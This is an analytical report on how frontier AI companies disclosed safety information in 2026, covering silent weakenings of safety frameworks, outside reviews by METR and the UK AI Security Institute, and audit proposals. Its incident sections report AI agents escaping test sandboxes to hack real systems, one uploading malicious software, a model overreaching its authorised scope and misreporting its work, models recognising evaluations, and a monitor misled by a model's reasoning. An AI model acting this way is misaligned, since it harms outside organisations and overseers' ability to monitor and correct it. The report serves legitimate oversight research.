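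Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement: tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, added that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. If the pressure was real, though, a strict promise can make a company's test results less trustworthy, and loosening it may improve disclosure even though it weakens the safeguard.

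Anthropic's announcement did not mention several smaller changes. Version 3.0 omits the company's earlier promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its basic set. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document without telling readers where they had gone.

An earlier change to the pause promise attracted less attention. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Executives could approve interim measures that were quicker or simpler but gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account. The company kept a narrower promise to pause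 training, which was still in version 2.2.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human coder, and the others were language models. Anthropic's Claude first coded all 710 commitments, and Zhu then checked 244 individually and a sample of the rest. Claude repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments on which any run disagreed with the earlier codes. Agreement between models shows that they can apply Zhu's rules consistently, but not that another expert would accept those rules. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the study, so a second coder without ties to it would have been better.

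Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their codes closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and on its direction, but matched much less well on whether the company had announced it. Agreement on announcement scored 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

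The strict rate nevertheless seems fairly robust. It fell only from 67% to 64% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, and the two other models produced rates within a few points of Zhu's on the sample. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, because Zhu decided that many apparently silent changes were partly announced. The strict rate drops further to 49%, and the lenient rate to 20%, if one announced change is enough to make a whole section of a framework count as announced.

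The finding that companies are less open about weakenings is less well supported, because it depends almost entirely on the "partly announced" code. It also rests on only 54 strengthenings, including four in Anthropic's version 3.0 and two in OpenAI's revision. The pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions, but the gap in Anthropic's version 3.0 is only two percentage points. The finding is plausible, but a second human coder could overturn it.

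Zhu made no comparison with other industries, so 64% may be normal for corporate policies. The study also cannot show whether California's SB 53 has helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to establish a trend. One of the later five is Naver's, a South Korean company that the law may not cover.

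Readers can check the coding because Zhu published the documents, the codes and the passages behind each decision. Zhu also promised to correct any code that a company shows to be wrong. No company seems to have replied publicly to the study so far.

### Why silence does not prove intent

A change is silent if readers could not learn about it from the company's account. The company may not have meant to hide it. Change log writers usually describe a revision by theme, such as making safeguards less prescriptive, and may not notice every sentence that changed under it. Zhu compares this to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which specialists at NASA each saw only part of the problem.

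That explanation would account for incomplete change logs, but not for logs that are vaguer about weakened rules than about other changes. Zhu thinks a better explanation is that organisations publicise the rules they add and say less about the ones they loosen. They need not be trying to deceive anyone, since the people who write the announcement may just be proud of the new measures.

Some companies have also been open about unpopular changes. Meta published its old and new release rules side by side. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, took significant responsibility for Anthropic's move away from hard commitments and expected it to upset people. He added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One commenter on the piece objected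 that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, an objection that even a complete record of changes would not answer.

### Trackers of policy edits

Outsiders also watch for changes that companies do not announce. Watchtower, run by the non-profit Midas Project, is probably the best-known tracker of AI companies' policies. It logs edits to the policies and apparent violations of them. Unlike Zhu's study, it does not estimate what share of changes companies leave out.

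Gallagher describes several of Watchtower's cases, along with the companies' replies:

- SpaceXAI set a rule in August 2025 against releasing models that lie more than half the time on MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards against misalignment that its framework appeared to require. It replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also act on their own for long periods.
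- Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode the same month without publishing new risk tests. It replied that the tests of the underlying model still applied, and later added that it had run further tests.

The first two disputes are about what a commitment means, so a list of edits cannot resolve them. But if a company later rewrites the disputed sentence, a tracker can preserve the wording that applied at the time.

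Automatic trackers catch more edits but also flag many trivial ones. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change to the web page for OpenAI's governance framework in September, but the change was only a missing "Loading…" message and a note about video playback.

Trackers can also find information that a company has published in an obscure place. In 2025 *Obsolete*, a publication about AI, asked Anthropic why it had not defined its next level of safeguards by then, as it had once promised. A spokesperson pointed to the October 2024 revision and to descriptions of past changes on the company's website. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the main version history did not explicitly mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up PDF did.

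### A duty to list every change

California requires companies to justify a material revision, and the European Code of Practice asks for a change log that states how and why the framework changed. A company can meet either duty by describing its changes in general terms. Zhu proposes also requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment, state whether the commitment became stronger or weaker, and let readers check the list against the text.

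Anthropic already does some of this in its notes on version 3.4, from July 2026. It explains that it used to require sharing the full risk report with all staff who had regular clearance, and now requires sharing it with at least 200 employees, so readers can see what changed and in which direction. But in the same list, Anthropic says it revised its threshold for automated research "to better track the threat model of concern", without saying whether the threshold is now higher or lower. It documents changes to its roadmap more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the old wording of every goal that the company has completed or meaningfully modified.

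A redline nearly meets the proposed duty because it shows every edit. Zhu tested this by tracing Anthropic's revision of its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five. In its written notes, Anthropic described two clarifications that it said did not significantly change the policy, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Someone who read only the notes and the change log would have missed a material change to which internal models a risk report must cover, and would not have learned whether another change weakened or strengthened the policy.

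But a redline does not separate important edits from trivial ones or show whether they strengthen or weaken the framework. A company could therefore comply in form only, by publishing a marked-up copy full of minor edits and leaving readers to find the few that matter. A redline of a complete rewrite, such as Anthropic's version 3.0, would mark almost every line. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for that one. A regulator would do better to require both a redline and a list of the important changes.

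Companies could still leave out a change by deciding it was not material, so someone would have to check the list. The EU's AI Office is well placed to do this because companies that sign the Code must send it each update within five business days. Auditors would also benefit from the list, because if they have only the current framework, they will treat it as the standard and never learn what the company used to promise.

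The duty would also need to cover every document that contains commitments, and every edit to those documents. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a change log covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the log against them. In early 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a different text under the same version number, and the new text no longer covered models that merely match the most capable ones.

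California's fines already give companies a reason to make few and vague promises, and requiring them to publicise every weakening would give them another. That would be a real drawback, but anyone who reads a framework can see that a promise is vague, whereas a promise the company has already removed is no longer there to see.

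## What outsiders found when given private access

Outsiders need private access to check a company's reports about its models, though they can learn what it has promised by comparing versions of its safety framework. METR has had private access several times since 2025, mostly at Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

### Anthropic's August risk report

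Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. It covers models that existed by 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and one it calls only "Model 2". Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rating:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, of the kind a model would need to do serious harm unnoticed.
- They are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic bases this on earlier models, on how it trained these ones and on its tests of them.
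- If a model did misbehave, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, though Anthropic calls this only "somewhat likely" for misalignment of that severe, unnoticed kind.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement is therefore unlikely to last, because models keep getting more capable.

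The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", because they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods would produce a reassuring report 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, such a report should lower the reader's estimate only to about 7%. If the methods would miss a high risk only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 1%.

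The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives public figures for Anthropic's most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents work at once, a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and about 50 high-priority cases a week go to human reviewers. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic told investors, in its October filing for a stock market listing, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Both accounts can be true because the figures describe a single platform, but someone who saw only the figures would probably overestimate the monitoring's coverage.

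Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review the report's honesty. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the model found the report mostly candid but one section more reassuring than the full record justified, and noted that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it. Mythos 5 is not an independent reviewer, since it is Anthropic's own model, but its view of the withheld material was similar to METR's.

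Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, and did neither. Its comments led to minor changes, but no conclusions changed. This is to Anthropic's credit, but the right to veto still weakens published reviews as a group as evidence, because readers might never learn of a review that a company had blocked.

### A closer look at the speed of research

METR had far more access for its next study. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research, since a large speed-up could suddenly produce dangerous abilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounts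 for most of the acceleration. The estimate is rough, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had reworded that threshold in July, so anyone who wants to check METR's judgement needs to know which wording applied.

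METR had criticised Anthropic on this subject before. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic was already planning changes to the public report, and METR published a second version of its review to account for them.

Readers can't check the November estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The lightweight October review had no redactions. A company may well be more willing to show outsiders its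 secrets if it controls what they publish, in which case deeper access makes reviewers better informed but not the public.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

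### Government testing before release

The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its staff found a way around the safeguards of every one, but finding a general method took several hours on newer models, compared with minutes on older ones.

When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, it found such a method after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account of the repair.

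That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI later said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that they also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

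### Models that suspect a test

Even private tests can be less reliable when a model suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and even a model that suspects a test may behave no differently. But when a model considers the possibility in 96% of scenarios, it is very hard to find out whether doing so changes its behaviour. In tests by Alder, a hypothetical company, the model said nothing about a test in 700 of 1,000 scenarios. With a model like Mythos 5.2, only about 40 would be left. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Those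 40 might also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter or simpler.

Developers can't correct for this by assuming that models behave worse in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what they are being tested for. To the company's surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The test scores were a poor guide to how often any one model would misbehave, but they were still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better tended to do better in real use.

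Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its August report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The problem could also get worse. *Loss of Oversight*, a study for the UK institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts to assess how it could become harder to audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents.

A developer could therefore report its test results accurately, believe its own conclusion and still be wrong. It can also overlook a risk. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not working on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors rate its models. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there. Anthropic's February risk report, published before the company discovered the gap, did not treat the platforms as a source of risk. A later search of the conversations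 found no clear malicious use, but Anthropic said the discovery made it think other unknown problems were more likely. In August it also revised its earlier rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

Preparing for an outside review can reveal such gaps before the reviewers read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. There is no sign that Anthropic knew in July that its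 announcement was incomplete.

### How a proper audit would work

Companies and reviewers have so far negotiated the terms of each review separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard system in which auditors would check a company's safety and security claims against private evidence, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including internal deployment, security and how it makes decisions about safety, because a model can do harm even if it is never released.

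The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about particular systems. The paper recommends this level for every frontier developer.
- **Level 2** requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the company as a whole. It is the near-term goal for the leading companies.
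- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet technically or organisationally possible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

On this scale, no outside reviewer can yet rule out serious deception. METR's October review, based on a single document, probably belongs near the bottom. The November study had access closer to level 2, but it covered one question rather than the whole company.

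Auditors would need to interview staff and see the inner workings of models, the training processes, and records of how the company uses its computing power and makes safety decisions. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, which would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. Such a rule would be useful for METR's October review, because the review appeared three months after the date of the models it covers.

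Companies could correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. They and the auditors could publish a shortened or redacted version, while the board, the executives and in some cases regulators would get the full text. The table compares the terms of four recent arrangements. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the last one, which Anthropic announced in October 2026.

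| Review | What the reviewers could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, misalignment section (October 2026) | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact. |
| Research speed-up at Anthropic (November 2026) | Extensive internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could say so, and say whether its findings depended on it. |
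| OpenAI's monitoring system (July–August 2026) | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | The reviewers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary. OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers could not independently disclose it. |
| METR's team inside Anthropic (from October 2026) | Tools and systems much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | METR needs no approval. Anthropic can redact limited subjects, such as customer data and some details of model design. |

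The newest terms are the closest to what Brundage and colleagues recommend. They still leave open how much Anthropic will remove in practice.

How to pay auditors is harder to settle. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please it, and a company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, work on standard terms and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a public-interest body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that review AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in how the field develops.

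### Goodwill, ties and staff

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared reviewers like METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

Gyges is right that outside testers lack authority. Anthropic chose not to give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and later chose to let the institute test Mythos 5.2. Laws could change this. In Illinois, audits become compulsory in 2028.

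Dependence on goodwill does not seem to have made METR timid. It published criticism of Anthropic in May, October and November, the last time two weeks before the company's shares began trading. But that was a fairly mild test of its independence, since investors may welcome news that a company's research is speeding up. METR would need more independence to conclude that a company should not release a model it was about to sell.

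METR is more financially independent than an auditor paid by the company it reviews. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Free use of models probably does not make METR dependent on the companies, although losing it would be an inconvenience.

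Personal ties may matter more. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Hiring creates a similar problem. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, describes AI companies hiring away the outside experts best placed to criticise them, and notes that a junior research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical pay of an American professor in fields such as economics. Waiting periods would help, but they would shrink an already small pool of reviewers.

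METR's team inside Anthropic has six people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He welcomed the access but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts gives an idea of the volume. The pilot at OpenAI shows that two researchers can find real problems in three weeks. A review that finds nothing is much less informative when the team is this small, because the team may not have looked in the right place.

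Private reviews have also concentrated on the biggest American companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of internal agents in early 2026, and Anthropic's risk reports have received the closest attention since. This focus makes some sense, because the most capable models are likely to pose the greatest risks and reviewers are scarce. But much of the detailed criticism therefore falls on companies that agreed to let reviewers in, while a company that refuses can look better because outsiders have less evidence about it. Outsiders can test a smaller firm's open-weight model without permission, but they need the firm's cooperation to examine how it trained the model or uses it internally.

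## What particular episodes show about disclosure

In 2026 the public learned about frontier AI from break-ins, government orders, leaks to the press and staff who resigned, as well as from company reports and outside reviews. These episodes show who finds out about a problem first, how long the news takes to reach everyone else, and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

### Models in other organisations' systems

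The public first learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from the company itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the incident. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the next day the staff connected the agents' activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, ten days after the agents had gained access.

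OpenAI went public within about a day of understanding what had happened, but it could have understood much sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI conceded that it should have responded faster to some of these early signs.

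The known damage also grew over time. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the agents had affected more outside organisations than it first reported, as ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) notes. OpenAI's full technical report, published on 26 August, added that the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

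Hugging Face could check what OpenAI's account said about Hugging Face's servers against its own records, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour. OpenAI also claims that its usual monitors would have caught the agents more than a day before they reached Hugging Face. Those monitors were not running on these tests, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily check the claim.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, so the incidents might never have become public if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

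Anthropic at first put too little blame on its models. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in a testing partner's setup had left the connection open. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real.

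In September, Anthropic withdrew much of its July account. It now thought the models had acted recklessly and had explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet. When its researchers re-ran the newest model from points partway through the incident, the model usually continued the attack, so the restraint reported in July may have been luck. Anthropic said it had made the earlier claims in a hurry to disclose. Readers waited six weeks for the correction, but a company that took longer to publish would have given them no account in the meantime.

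Anthropic also published a transcript of the incident that worried it most, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and 15 real systems installed it. Outside researchers can check that part of the analysis.

Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August and received a reply on 24 August. On 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs and had not fully answered most of the questions, which included how often its internal models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year and whether the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic announced a fourth incident, from January, which it had found in August. The published dates do not show whether it found this incident before it replied to Casar.

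Casar also objected that nobody outside the company could test its claim that the safeguards on released models would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic later found in its own tests that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the first three incidents. But one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to also treat the environment as simulated.

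Irregular, the partner that had built Anthropic's tests, had also tested OpenAI's models. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted it, Irregular told OpenAI that one of those models had broken into a real website during a similar exercise. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August, along with two unauthorised actions that the UK AI Security Institute had detected on 28 July and reported to the company on 3 August. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

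OpenAI was faster to disclose a new incident in September. A research model in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot on the 20th, and OpenAI announced this on the 25th, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It is unclear whether this alert was in that category, but because OpenAI published both the rule and the times, readers can at least ask whether the rule applied.

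### A model that nobody outside could test

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision on the record. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI found it hard to make the model persistent without making it overreach. The company planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model.

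Outsiders could check almost none of this. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the Journal's story did not name the evaluations. Without the names or the scores, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI held back a dangerous model or one that was slightly worse than the last. California's duty to report on new models applies only to models a company releases, so once OpenAI shelved Astra, it no longer had that legal reason to publish the results.

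The decision to give up a planned product is still some evidence of caution because, unlike a press statement, it costs money. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how valuable the product would have been.

### When the government acted first

In June the US government restricted two Anthropic models based on evidence it had not fully shared with the company. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using the models, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

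Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disclosed the order the same day. The company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had described the problem only verbally. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

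The fuller explanation came 18 days later, when the government lifted the restrictions. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still built a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often.

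Anthropic named the models it compared but not the flaws, so readers could not repeat the comparison. It also reported that the government's own testers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*), but that does not explain why they had restricted it. Most of what the public knows about the evidence therefore comes from a company with a commercial reason to play it down.

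US officials asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which it had been showing them for about a month. Sam Altman told staff about the request on 24 June, according to two people who spoke to The Information, and the news was public the next day. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that only about 20 government-approved companies would have access at first, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not name the companies.

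Both companies accepted a role for the government but objected to the lack of a clear process. Anthropic wanted one set out in law and based on technical facts. OpenAI said that this kind of approval should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the restrictions undercut the president's own strategy of winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The administration had not published a standard that models had to meet, because it was still writing one.

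One result is that officials will hear more in private. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify it promptly of serious misuse, and share threat reports with it before publishing them.

### A result that experts could test

Anthropic's November work on encryption is the year's best example of a capability that outsiders could judge on the evidence. It concerned lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic shared its results with several cryptographers on 16 November, and it also gave drafts to the US government. On 30 November it published four papers. The same day, a new panel of outside experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice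 Cryptography* (2026).

The main paper describes a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind two American encryption standards. The work it requires grows much more slowly with key length than experts had expected. At the key lengths people use, though, the attack is far slower than known attacks. The number of quantum operations it would need has at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The other three papers increased confidence in a less efficient kind of lattice system.

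The panel agreed that the standards were safe for now and advised organisations to keep adopting them. But it expected the attack to improve and wanted standards based on a wider range of mathematics. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

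The papers are public, so anyone with the training can check them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that a computer had also checked the proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits pointed out that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist yet. That limits what experts can say about the resources a real attack would need, but they can still check whether the mathematics is right.

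Anthropic's failed attempts are harder to check than its success. It said it had found no better attack using ordinary computers and had been unable to turn the quantum attack into a practical threat. Readers would need to know how hard it had tried, with which model and how much computing power, before they could treat this as reassuring. Anthropic had not released the model, so they could not repeat the attempts themselves.

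The two weeks of private review made the announcement more reliable, but rumours began before the review ended. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a breakthrough was coming but would not endanger systems in use. Two days later an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the panel's website, which set off speculation that AI had broken the encryption behind banks and messaging apps. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure the public. Anthropic could probably have prevented much of the alarm with a short statement that no system in use was at risk.

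Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that in the same week, the US National Security Agency and companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI urged a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption. The Record traced the officials' warning to other, still unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. Outsiders could examine Anthropic's four papers in detail but had to take the officials' word for the more urgent problem.

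### Resignations and subpoenas

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

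Robinson's criticism deserves attention because few people were better placed to compare OpenAI's evidence with what the company published. But outsiders cannot test a judgement about culture. If a former employee instead says that a system card left out a particular result, a regulator can ask to see that result.

Whistleblowing also depends on staff recognising what they have seen. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May, seven weeks before the public learned of it. By the company's account, the information did not reach the right leaders, and nothing in that account suggests that anyone tried to hide it. Legal protection for whistleblowers would not have helped much, because nobody seems to have realised there was anything to report. The fastest leak from inside a company in these episodes was about a product launch and described the limits on GPT-5.6.

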